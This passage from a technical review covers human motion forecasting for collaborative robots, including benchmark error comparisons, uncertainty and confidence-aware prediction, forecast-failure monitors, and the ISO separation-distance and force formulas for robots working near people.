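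Comparing models within one study is safer than comparing results across studies. Hossain and colleagues ran 18 models, including their own, on nine tests drawn from eight datasets. A fine-tuned siMLPe had the best average rank for position error, ahead of seven generative models published between 2023 and 2026. This suggests that newer designs have gained little on this measure, though Hossain and colleagues did the training or fine-tuning themselves, and generative models are designed more to produce a range of plausible futures than to minimize average error.

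Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the recent movement of both the person and the robot to predict how the person will move. They report lower errors for their network, AINet, than for the eight earlier methods they compared it with. They tested on CHICO and two other datasets, CoMaD and HARPER. CoMaD shows people sharing kitchen tasks with a robot arm. HARPER, from *Exploring 3D Human Pose Estimation and Forecasting from the Robot's Perspective* (2024), shows people walking around, touching and bumping into a four-legged robot.

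| Dataset | siMLPe, 400 ms | AINet, 400 ms | siMLPe, 1 s | AINet, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaD | 21.9 mm | 20.9 mm | 47.9 mm | 46.7 mm |
| CHICO | 47.6 mm | 45.8 mm | 83.0 mm | 78.7 mm |
| HARPER | 32.4 mm | 29.3 mm | 106.2 mm | 100.1 mm |

The siMLPe figures are for the version that uses only the person's data as input. AINet's advantage on CHICO is 2 to 4 mm, while the ground-truth positions in that dataset are off by 25 mm on average. A difference this small can be real when averaged over thousands of movements, but it would hardly change how close a robot can safely get to a person.

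### What an average hides from a safety engineer

A low mean error can hide a large error at one joint. If a forecast misses 14 of a person's 15 joints by 30 mm and the right hand by 300 mm, the mean error is only 48 mm. Sampieri and colleagues' network had almost the same mean error, 49 mm, when forecasting 400 ms ahead on the CHICO dataset. In practice, forecasts are least accurate for the hands. In that test, the error for the right hand was 70 mm at 400 ms. At one second it was 126 mm, compared with 85 mm for the whole body.

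The average also mixes easy movements with hard ones. On HARPER, AINet's error at one second was 40 mm when people followed the robot in a circle and then avoided it, but 183 mm when they walked into it sideways.

An activity with a low forecasting error can still be unsafe. Of the seven CHICO tasks, polishing a tile had the lowest error at 400 ms, but Sampieri and colleagues attribute most of the recorded collisions to it, because people leaning over the tile couldn't see the robot. The forecasting scores don't reflect these collisions because the test excluded every sequence that contained one.

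Sampieri and colleagues tested collision prediction separately. The operators collided 226 times with the arm, which moved at no more than 20 cm a second. For a test set with 21 collisions, the researchers compared each forecast of the person's movement with the robot's known path and counted a predicted gap of under 13 cm as a warning.

| Network | Position error at 1 s | Collisions found | Warnings that were correct |
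|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-RNN-GCN | 91.6 mm | 58% | 63% |
| MSR-GCN | 90.7 mm | 30% | 63% |
| STS-GCN | 87.4 mm | 61% | 68% |
| SeS-GCN (their own) | 85.3 mm | 54% | 84% |

The network with the lowest position error missed nearly half the collisions. The network with the highest error found slightly more collisions, but there were so few in total that the difference may be chance. MSR-GCN had nearly the same position error as DCT-RNN-GCN but found only about half as many collisions.

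Position error also ignores direction. If a hand is 8 cm closer to the robot than predicted, the robot may hit it. If the hand is 8 cm further away, the robot only waits unnecessarily, but the measured error is the same. A safety engineer would need to know how often, and by how much, the body part nearest the robot comes closer than predicted.

### One forecast for two cups

Averaging causes a different problem when the person might do either of two things. In the earlier example, cups A and B stand 60 cm apart. Before the hand moves, the person is equally likely to reach for either, so the average of the two end points is midway between the cups, 30 cm from each, where neither reach would end.

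A network that must give a single answer will tend to predict the midpoint between the two cups if it is trained to minimise squared error. The midpoint always has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 m². Choosing one cup gives an error of zero half the time and 0.6² = 0.36 m² the other half, which averages 0.18 m², twice the midpoint's error.

The mean per-joint position error uses plain distance, so it scores the two forecasts equally. The midpoint is always 30 cm off. A guess of cup B is right half the time and 60 cm off the other half, which also averages 30 cm. But a robot that relies on the midpoint will avoid an empty patch of table and may move its arm into the path of a hand reaching for one of the cups.

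The problem shrinks gradually as evidence comes in. When the hand has reached (0.1, 0.2) and cup B has an 84% posterior probability of being the goal, the average end point is still 10 cm short of cup B.

Adding a spread to the average doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 95% of the reaches for a cup end within 6 cm of it, measured along the line between the cups. A single Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to reaches for both cups peaks midway between them, and its 95% range is about 1.2 m wide. The robot would have to treat most of the table as possibly occupied, and the empty middle as the most likely place for the hand. A mixture of two Gaussians, one at each cup, covers 95% of the reaches with two ranges of 12 cm each.

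### Ways to express uncertainty

A mixture works well when the robot has a list of goals, because the goal posterior can supply the weights. Park and colleagues do something similar with Gaussian processes, which predict a movement from its similarity to recorded examples and become less certain as the similarity falls. They train one for each type of action, such as reaching for a particular place, and weight its forecast by the probability of that action. If two actions are equally likely, each forecast gets half the weight in collision avoidance. Park and colleagues argue that this loses little, because when the robot can't yet tell two actions apart, the movements predicted for them over the next moment overlap, and the overlapping region still gets full weight. That holds for the first few tenths of a second, but the predicted movements no longer overlap by the time the hand is near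 a cup.

Generative models can forecast movement without a list of possible goals. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement, so each run gives a different plausible future. If a person is equally likely to reach for either of two cups, about 50 of 100 runs might end at each. The drawbacks are the computing time and the risk of missing rare movements. A movement with a 1% chance of happening has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 100 samples.

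How a robot should respond to an uncertain forecast also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Some of it comes from the person, who may reach for either cup after the same starting movement, and recording more reaches won't remove it. The rest comes from having too few examples of similar movements in the model's training data, and it shrinks as more are added. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. If the model is sound and only the person is unpredictable, the robot can plan for both cups. But when the model lacks data, even its estimate of the spread of possible movements may be wrong, so the robot should rely on the forecast less.

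One way to measure ignorance is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. Another is to run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, as Pettersson and Falkman did with gaze data. Both multiply the computing time. SPARC needs only one run because it uses a Bayesian last layer, in which the weights of the final layer have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The mathematics reduces to multiplying the covariance by a factor κ:

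κ = 1 + φᵀ (λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ

Here φ is the list of numerical features that reaches the last layer for the current movement, and each φᵢ is the same list for a training example. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how firmly the weights were fixed before training. With only one feature, the formula would be κ = 1 + φ² ÷ (λ + Σφᵢ²). If λ = 1 and there are 100 training examples, all with φᵢ = 1, a new movement with φ = 1 gives κ = 1.01, which hardly changes the covariance. A movement with φ = 10 gives κ = 1.99, which nearly doubles it.

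On Human3.6M, the 10% of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error, so a robot could use κ to decide when to be more careful. But κ measures only how unusual a movement is in the network's own features, so it stays low if the network encodes a strange movement much like a familiar one.

SPARC ranked first on all nine tests on a score that penalises both inaccurate and overconfident forecasts. Some of the other models were unlikely to do well on that score, because Hossain and colleagues gave every model without its own estimate of uncertainty a fixed spread of 17 mm, which is far too narrow a second ahead. SPARC's output is still a single Gaussian, so if a person might reach for either of two cups, its forecast would peak between them.

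### Forecasts that depend on the robot's plan

If the robot is about to take cup A, the person will probably take cup B. A forecaster that isn't given the robot's plan has to allow for both possibilities, and the robot may then treat both cups as unsafe to reach for. The INTERACT system mentioned earlier avoids this by giving its network the gripper's target position, along with the last second of both partners' movement (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, *InteRACT*, 2023). The network then forecasts the next second, assuming the robot carries out its plan.

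Training such a network requires recordings of people reacting to robots, which are scarce. Kedia and colleagues started with recordings of people, both alone and in pairs, and taught the network to predict one person's movement from what the other was about to do. They then fine-tuned it on 217 short episodes with a robot arm. A human operator in a motion-capture suit steered the arm with their hand, so every robot pose had a matching human pose. The researchers used these paired poses to train the network to represent the robot's arm much as it represents a person's.

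Forecasts that used the robot's plan had lower errors in all three human–robot tasks than forecasts without it. Training on the robot episodes alone gave much worse results. But the tasks favoured the method. In one, the person was to wait if the robot reached for the nearer of two objects in a cabinet, and to take the nearer object if the robot reached for the other. The robot's plan therefore almost completely determined what the person did, which is less true of ordinary work.

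Planning with such forecasts is also risky because people in these recordings wait when the robot moves first. A robot comparing possible plans could therefore predict that moving first will reliably clear the way, and it would hit anyone who didn't notice it and wait. Kedia and colleagues hadn't yet tested the forecasts in live planning, and they recommend separate safety mechanisms in case a forecast is wrong.

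Giving a network the robot's past movement can improve its forecasts slightly or make them worse. Liu and colleagues found that adding this input to AINet, together with the parts of the network that process it, reduced the error at one second by 0.4 mm on CoMaD, 2.3 mm on CHICO and 3.6 mm on HARPER. The input made some other networks less accurate, including IAFormer, whose error on CHICO rose from 88 to 120 mm.

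### Forecasts weighted by their cost

A small error in the forecast usually makes no difference to what the robot should do. It matters when a hand enters the robot's space, but such moments are rare in the recordings, so ordinary training gives them little weight. In *ManiCast*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2023) wanted forecasts that would lead the robot to judge the cost of each of its plans correctly, even if the predicted pose was slightly off.

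Training on that cost directly is difficult, partly because a collision check returns only yes or no, which doesn't show how to improve the forecast. They approximated it by taking half of the training examples from moments when the person's movement could make a robot plan costly, such as when a hand reached into the robot's space. In one version, they also weighted wrist errors five times as heavily as other errors.

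The test used recorded handovers, in which the robot had to work out where the person would hold out the object. By the usual measure, average error across all joints, one-second forecasts were about equally accurate with ordinary fine-tuning (54.6 mm) and with ManiCast without the extra weight on the wrists (54.7 mm). But compared with tracking the person's current pose, ManiCast let the robot identify the handover position 0.45 seconds sooner, and ordinary fine-tuning only 0.19 seconds sooner.

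There were only ten handovers, and the standard errors were 0.12 and 0.05 seconds. The person's movements were also a recording, so they couldn't change in response to the robot. In a second task, the robot stirred a pot and had to draw back when someone reached in to add vegetables. The version that gave extra weight to the wrists made the robot stop soonest, but it also produced one false alarm in nine.

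### People filmed alone and people with a partner

Forecasts often have lower errors for people beside robots than for people filmed alone, but people at a workbench also move less. Sampieri and colleagues trained and tested the same network design on Human3.6M, which records people alone, and on CHICO, which records people beside a robot. When forecasting one second ahead, the network had an error of 114 mm on Human3.6M and 85 mm on CHICO. Repeating the last pose gave errors of 153 mm and 111 mm. Compared with that baseline, the network reduced the error by 26% on Human3.6M and 23% on CHICO, so it forecast about equally well on both.

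A network forecasts less accurately on a kind of recording it wasn't trained on. Kedia and colleagues trained a forecaster on AMASS, which has over 40 hours of recordings of people moving alone, and tested it on pairs of people doing kitchen tasks together. The table gives its error in forecasting wrist position one second ahead, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the kitchen tasks.

| Test movements | Trained on people alone | After fine-tuning |
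|---|---|---|
| People alone (AMASS) | 155 mm | 219 mm |
| Handovers, whole recording | 100 mm | 79 mm |
| Handovers, during the exchange | 147 mm | 125 mm |
| Stirring, whole recording | 154 mm | 113 mm |
| Stirring, as the partner reaches in or withdraws | 234 mm | 180 mm |
| Setting a table together | 186 mm | 151 mm |

Over the whole stirring task, the network trained on people moving alone was as accurate as it had been on AMASS. Its error was 50% higher when the partner's hand entered or left the space around the pot, which is when the robot most needs the forecast. Fine-tuning helped, but it made forecasts for people moving alone much worse.

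These recordings involved only two people, both human partners in the task, so the figures show the effect of a new task and a partner, not of a robot. A robot arm did use the forecasts in the stirring test. With the network trained only on recordings of people by themselves, the arm stopped 0.14 seconds later than one that assumed the person would stay still, enough time for a hand moving at 2 m/s to travel 28 cm.

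## Noticing when the model of the person stops fitting

Suppose a third object, C, stands at (0.2, 0.4), 10 cm to the left of cup B. As before, the hand moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), which is halfway to C. The table compares a robot that has only the cups on its list of goals with one that also has C. Both use β = 30 and start with no preference.

| Goal | Extra distance | Relative likelihood | Posterior, cups only | Posterior, all three |
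|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup A | 0.1708 m | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Cup B | 0.0064 m | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Object C | 0 m | 1 | not listed | 0.55 |

The robot that considers only cups A and B is far more certain than the one that also considers C, and it is wrong if the person wants C. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, whether or not the true goal is among them. A posterior of 0.99 for cup B means that B explains the movement much better than A does, but B may still explain it badly. This is a case of misspecification, in which the robot's model cannot represent the truth about the person.

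*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a simulated robot arm that helps its operator steer it. The arm was given two possible goals, but the test movement went straight to a third. The probability it assigned to one of its two goals quickly rose to 1. If the arm had taken control in proportion to that probability, the operator would have had no control.

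### Treating β as confidence in the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently describes the person, although it is often read as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their path looks aimless to a robot that can't detect the spill. The robot can still detect that its forecasts have become less reliable without identifying the reason for the detour.

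Their robot therefore estimates β while it works. It keeps a belief over about ten possible values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates it with every observed step:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(step | β, goal)

The likelihood here must be the full noisily rational formula, including the denominator that the shorter path formula leaves out. Without the denominator, the likelihood is exp(−β × extra distance), which is never higher than at β = 0, so the robot would conclude that everybody moves at random. When the denominator is included, a high β concentrates the probability on the few steps that lead almost straight to the goal, so direct steps count as evidence for a high β and roundabout steps as evidence for a low one.

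Suppose the hand moves in 5.6 cm steps and can go in any direction, so four steps cover the movement in the example. If the person instead pulls their hand straight back, away from both cups, the first step is about seven times less likely at β = 30 than at β = 0, and four such steps together are about 3,000 times less likely. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers the four steps in 0.11 seconds, so in principle the robot can lose confidence in its model well before the reach would have ended.

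The robot then makes a forecast for each value of β and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that value. As low values become more probable, the forecast spreads out. For a cup 50 cm away, the hand's next step has a 64% chance of falling within 45 degrees of the direct line at β = 30, but only a 25% chance at β = 0.

The robot has to give old evidence less weight over time, or a long stretch of predictable movement would make it slow to notice a change. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues' robot moves its belief slightly back towards equal weights, much as a robot that tracks changing goals keeps every goal's probability above zero. If the person has several possible goals, the robot can keep one belief over every combination of goal and β. Low values of β then account for movements that fit none of the goals.

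### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, 48 walks in all. They replayed each recording while a simulated small four-rotor drone flew through the same space to its own destination. The drone rejected any plan with a predicted collision probability above 1%. The researchers compared the version that estimated β with two versions that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 (little trust in the model) and the other at 10 (firm trust).

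When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, the three versions kept similar distances from them and took similar amounts of time, so estimating β did no harm. In the second setting, people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's map. The version that estimated β nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the person.

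In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not a known goal. All three versions kept about the same distance from people, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. The evidence for a safety gain therefore comes only from the spill setting.

Even the drone with a low β of 0.05 came too close to people avoiding the spill. Part of the reason may be that a very low β describes aimless movement. Random steps partly cancel out, so after ten steps of 5.6 cm a hand would typically be only 18 cm from where it began, with less than a 0.1% chance of being more than 50 cm away. A hand heading straight for an unlisted goal covers 56 cm in the same ten steps. A low-β forecast covers every direction but underestimates how far a person with a purpose can get, and a 1% limit on collision probability would let the robot ignore that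 case. Frequent replanning helps because each new forecast starts from the person's current position.

Two simplifications make the collision figures less certain. First, the drone's model assumes people don't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues consider this reasonable for a light drone that is supposed to stay out of the way, and a person who dodges it only adds to the safety margin. But people at a shared table react to a robot arm all the time, and replayed recordings can't show those reactions.

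The drone also estimates the risk of a whole plan by taking the risk at its most dangerous moment. If each of ten moments carries a 1% risk, the estimate is 1%. If the ten risks were independent, the plan's actual risk would be 9.6%. A walking person's successive positions are closely related, so the actual risk is between these figures, and the estimate can err only by being too low. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on replanning to correct it.

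### An unlisted goal beside a listed one

The method works when the person's movement looks inefficient for every goal on the list, but a hand on its way to object C doesn't look inefficient for reaching cup B. With B as the assumed goal, the four steps from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2) are about 71 times as likely at β = 30 as under random movement. Moving the same distance straight towards B would have given a factor of 86. The robot therefore becomes more confident in its model even though the model doesn't include C, the object the person is reaching for.

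Continuing to C doesn't reveal the mistake either. By the last step, the hand is moving well to the left of the line to B, but that step is still 1.8 times as likely at β = 30 as under random movement. Even stopping at C may not lower β. If the score depends only on distance, a pause adds no detour, so it scores as well as a step straight to the cup.

Zurek and colleagues use a quicker estimate of β, which leads to the same conclusion:

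β ≈ (number of steps × dimensions of movement) ÷ (2 × extra cost)

With the extra distances from the table example as the cost, and four steps in two dimensions, the hand heading for C gives β ≈ 620 for cup B, and the hand pulled back from the cups gives about 10. In their own test, the path to the unlisted goal passed near one of the listed goals but was a poor way of reaching either, so the estimates for both stayed low enough for the operator to keep full control, even though the belief in one goal had gone to 1.

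Confusing two goals 10 cm apart hardly matters for a drone avoiding a walking person, but it can matter a great deal for a robot working within arm's reach. The robot may expect the hand to move on to the other goal and plan to put its gripper where the hand has stopped. A more complete list of possible goals would help more than a better estimate of β. The robot could use a network like that of Ha and colleagues, which scores every point in a 3D scan as a possible goal.

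### Faster estimates and people who react

Calculating a probability for every position a person might occupy takes so long that earlier demonstrations were limited to slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles. Each particle gets a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps that fit them. The particles' resulting positions form the forecast. Since no particle depends on the others, a graphics processor can move them all at once.

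With ten possible goals and five values of β, a ten-step forecast for one person takes 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor, or 125 forecasts a second. The compiled program takes 0.23 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the graphics processor makes it about 29 times faster. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 32 cm in 0.23 seconds and about 1 cm in 0.008. Lu and colleagues report a speed-up of 300 times because they compare against their uncompiled program, which took 2.5 seconds on the ordinary processor.

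A wheeled robot used these forecasts to drive among five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at an average of 0.7 m/s. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program produced 11 forecasts a second. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. Such movement then has zero probability at every value of β, so the robot can't forecast that a standing person will suddenly stride off, however low its confidence falls.

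The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and to people not matching the model. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does allow for it, in a system for self-driving cars. The system models the encounter as a game in which the human driver either leads, expecting the robot to give way, or follows and gives way to the robot. The robot estimates the driver's role and β together. A safety monitor then computes the situations in which the robot could not avoid a collision, counting only the human manoeuvres that are reasonably likely under the model.

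If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, β falls and all manoeuvres become about equally likely. The monitor then protects against everything the other car can physically do, including driving purposefully in an unexpected direction, which avoids the weakness of the random-walk forecast. In simulation and on recordings of real traffic, the monitor interfered less than one that always assumes the worst.

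The idea also works with learned forecasters such as *Trajectron++*, a neural network that predicts where road users will go, partly from the behaviour of nearby cars. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a scene in which a human-driven car pulls into a junction too early while the cars around it stay behind the stop line. The network predicts that it will stay too. With a confidence estimate, a robot car approaching at 21 m/s detects the danger 47.8 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the stop line. Without the estimate, it detects the danger at 5.8 metres, or 0.3 seconds, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

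### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned forecaster can also fail when its input is unlike anything in its training data, which engineers call an out-of-distribution input. A network trained on people standing at a bench may be given data showing a person kneeling to pick up a dropped screw, and it will still return a forecast. The κ score of Hossain and colleagues can detect such inputs. Other detectors use the network's forecast, its weights, or its recent errors.

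*Toward Reliable Human Pose Forecasting with Uncertainty* (Saadatnejad, Mirmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check whether a forecast resembles a familiar kind of movement. A separate network compresses movements from the training data into short codes and sorts the codes into clusters. It then calculates the probability that a new forecast belongs to each cluster. The forecast counts as familiar if one cluster clearly fits, and as doubtful if the probabilities are spread over many. The method works with any forecaster because it needs only the forecaster's output.

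The detector was tested with a forecaster trained only on walking. Its AUROC score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar movement (here, sitting or sitting down) a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.90 | 10.4 ms |
| One network run ten times with random parts off | 0.92 | 19.0 ms |
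| Movement clusters | 0.95 | 6.2 ms |

Sitting and walking are easy to tell apart, so these scores are weak evidence that the method would detect a reach that is only slightly unusual. A forecaster could also turn a strange input into a familiar-looking forecast that would still fit the clusters. An unfamiliar movement isn't always hard to predict, either. When Saadatnejad and colleagues applied forecasters to a dataset they hadn't been trained on, the doubt score rose for all three networks, but two of them made slightly smaller errors than before.

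Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, estimate uncertainty from the network's weights instead. Training data fix some combinations of weights and leave others almost free. If a small change to the almost free combinations would noticeably alter the output for a new input, the network has learned little about inputs of that kind. A full record of which combinations are fixed would take too much memory for a large network, so they store a compressed version. The score works on networks that are already trained.

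Neither approach can detect when a familiar movement has an unexpected purpose. A reach for object C looks like any other reach. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses Miani and colleagues' score to reject unfamiliar inputs and keeps using the last accepted forecast instead. On the paper's test data, this removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures.

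### Watching the forecaster's errors

The most direct way to detect a bad forecast is to compare it with what the person does next. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) monitors the errors of models that predict paths in road traffic. It focuses on silent failures, in which accuracy has collapsed but the predicted paths still look plausible and the network's uncertainty estimate has not risen.

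A single large error proves little. Even in normal driving, errors switch between a low level in calm traffic and a high level in complicated situations. The monitor therefore learns what normal pairs of successive errors look like, including the usual switching. It then takes the errors in blocks of 50 and measures how far each block departs from that pattern. A running total, W, collects the evidence:

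W = the larger of 0 and (previous W + departure − allowance)

The allowance is about the size of a normal block's departure, so W stays near zero in ordinary conditions. When W passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The delay in detecting a real change grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, but the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with it.

Guo and Su tested the monitor on recorded traffic in which they had shifted the vehicles' paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecasting errors. The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on motorways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic, the best scores of the methods compared.

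This method is too slow for a single reach, though. At 25 images a second, collecting a block of 50 errors takes two seconds, and the robot can't calculate the error of a one-second forecast until that second has passed. By then the hand has arrived. A workbench robot could use such a monitor to detect that a new worker moves differently from the people in its training data, and use β to react within a movement.

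### What the robot should do next

Monitors often raise false alarms, which limits how drastically a robot can respond. When Guo and Su set their monitor to catch 95% of the altered motorway scenes, it also flagged 24% of the normal ones. If a monitor at the cart table had the same rates and one reach in a hundred was unusual, then in 1,000 reaches it would catch nine or ten of the ten unusual ones. It would also raise about 240 false alarms, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stand still for much of the day.

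Widening the forecast is the mildest response. It takes effect at the next planning step, it grows and shrinks with the evidence, and a false alarm causes only a small detour. It protects the person only if the wider forecast includes what they actually do. In a tight space it can also bring the robot to a stop, as Lu and colleagues found when the forecasts filled the room.

Slowing down doesn't depend on any forecast. A slow arm needs less time to stop, gives the person more time to notice it, and does less harm if they collide. Contact can still happen, because the person may be moving fast. All the collisions that Sampieri and colleagues recorded involved a slow-moving arm.

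Stopping is the strongest response if the robot brakes early enough, because the person's hand keeps moving while the robot's arm slows down. An arm stopped halfway across the table is also an obstacle that people can walk or reach into, so moving to a known safe position may be better than stopping on the spot.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback of this kind built for a quadcopter. A person watches sample flights and ends any that look unsafe, and the program stores the situation at that moment. In later flights, it raises a warning when the drone's planned path comes too close to a stored situation, and a backup mode steers the drone towards states that were safe in the past. The program sets the threshold for "too close" so that it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights, provided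 conditions stay the same. It doesn't limit false alarms in the same way. Because it looks for resemblance to past failures, it could also miss a completely new kind of failure that a detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch.

Of these responses, only asking the person can add a missing goal to the robot's list. In Zurek and colleagues' system, the operator's share of control is 1 ÷ β, capped at 100%. At β = 4 the operator's commands count for a quarter of the movement, and at β = 1 or below the operator has full control. If β is low for every goal on the list, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list.

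Eleven people tried this on the simulated arm, steering it with a keyboard. When the task was missing from the list, they made smaller errors and used less effort than with a system that always helped towards the most likely listed goal. After five demonstrations, the arm could also help with the new tasks, and pouring from a cup took clearly less effort than without help. But a very clumsy operator doing a familiar task can look like someone doing a new one, and the robot would then ask for demonstrations it doesn't need.

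Asking also takes seconds, so it can't replace the faster responses. At the cart table, the robot could widen its forecast as soon as the hand leaves the expected paths, slow down if its confidence stays low, and wait until the hand is back at the cart to ask what the person was reaching for.

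## The minimum distance set by safety standards

A forecast can fail without warning, so the safety rules for industrial robots set a minimum distance that doesn't depend on forecasts. The main rules are in ISO 10218-2, a standard for companies that install robots in factories. Standards aren't laws, but following one is a common way to show that a machine meets legal safety requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition in February 2025. That edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people.

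*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts of the standard. The formula for the protective separation distance used to be guidance in a separate document. It is now in Annex L, a normative part of the standard, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person moved to Annex M, which is informative, meaning it offers guidance.

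The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless on its own may be dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt. Under the standard, only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can count as collaborative.

### Staying apart or limiting the impact

In speed and separation monitoring, a moving robot must not touch a person. It slows down as someone approaches and stops before the gap falls below the protective separation distance. Many factories do this with fixed zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows to half speed when a person is halfway across the warning field, and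 stops when they reach the protective field. Such a scanner detects only that something large enough has entered a zone, so the robot responds the same way to a hand and a head.

The alternative is power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for that part of the body. The limits come from studies of when people start to feel pain. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's estimate of the force of an impact:

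F = v × √(μ × k), where μ = 1 ÷ (1/robot mass + 1/body part mass)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The robot mass is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has a robot mass of 12 kg. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. At 1 m/s, the force is then about 207 newtons. If the arm pins the hand against the table, the hand can't recoil. One way to model this is to make the hand's mass infinite, which raises the force to 949 newtons, more than four times as much.

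The specification has separate limits for a trapped body part and for one that can recoil, but Kirschner and colleagues found that its definitions conflict. If a robot strikes a trapped hand and immediately backs away, the contact could fall under either limit, so two engineers could allow different speeds for the same robot.

Power and force limiting lets a robot work within arm's reach of a person, but usually slowly. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues combined it with separation monitoring in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). Their robot arm moved at up to 1 m/s until any part of the person came within a set distance, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, a speed chosen to keep collision forces within the limits. It stopped only when the person's head came too close. This worked better in their mock task than the other settings they tried, but it relied on a camera and body-tracking software that had no safety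 rating.

### The distance, term by term

The protective separation distance adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot has stopped, plus allowances for what the sensors miss. Svarny and colleagues give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three terms depend on the equipment, and the values here are assumed.

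| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.05 m |
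| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
| S | Total | | 1.00 m |

The braking distance has a factor of one half because a robot that brakes steadily from 1 m/s averages half that speed.

The intrusion distance, C, allows for gaps in sensor coverage. A light curtain, for example, is a row of parallel beams, and fingers can pass between them before the hand breaks one. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this distance in millimetres as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 mm, the robot must be 128 mm farther away.

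The position allowances have to cover large errors, not just typical ones, so an allowance equal to the CHICO cameras' average error of 25 mm would be too small.

### How fast the standards assume people move

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, which covers where to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. ISO (2024) replaced the 2010 edition with the current third edition. However, the new robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, specifically cites the 2010 edition, and a dated reference applies only to the edition it names. A company that follows the robot standard exactly therefore still uses the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

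The assumed speeds are the same in both editions. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that the 2024 edition uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. If the calculation with 2 m/s gives more than half a metre, the engineer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. In the example, 2 m/s gives 1.16 metres, so the engineer may use 1.6 m/s, which gives 1.00 metre. The rule makes sense because an arm can reach only a short distance, and a person has to walk to cover a longer one.

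ISO justifies both speeds by long practical experience, but people can move faster. ISO 13855 doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, so someone who trips and falls towards the robot can close the gap faster than the formula allows for. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 or over.

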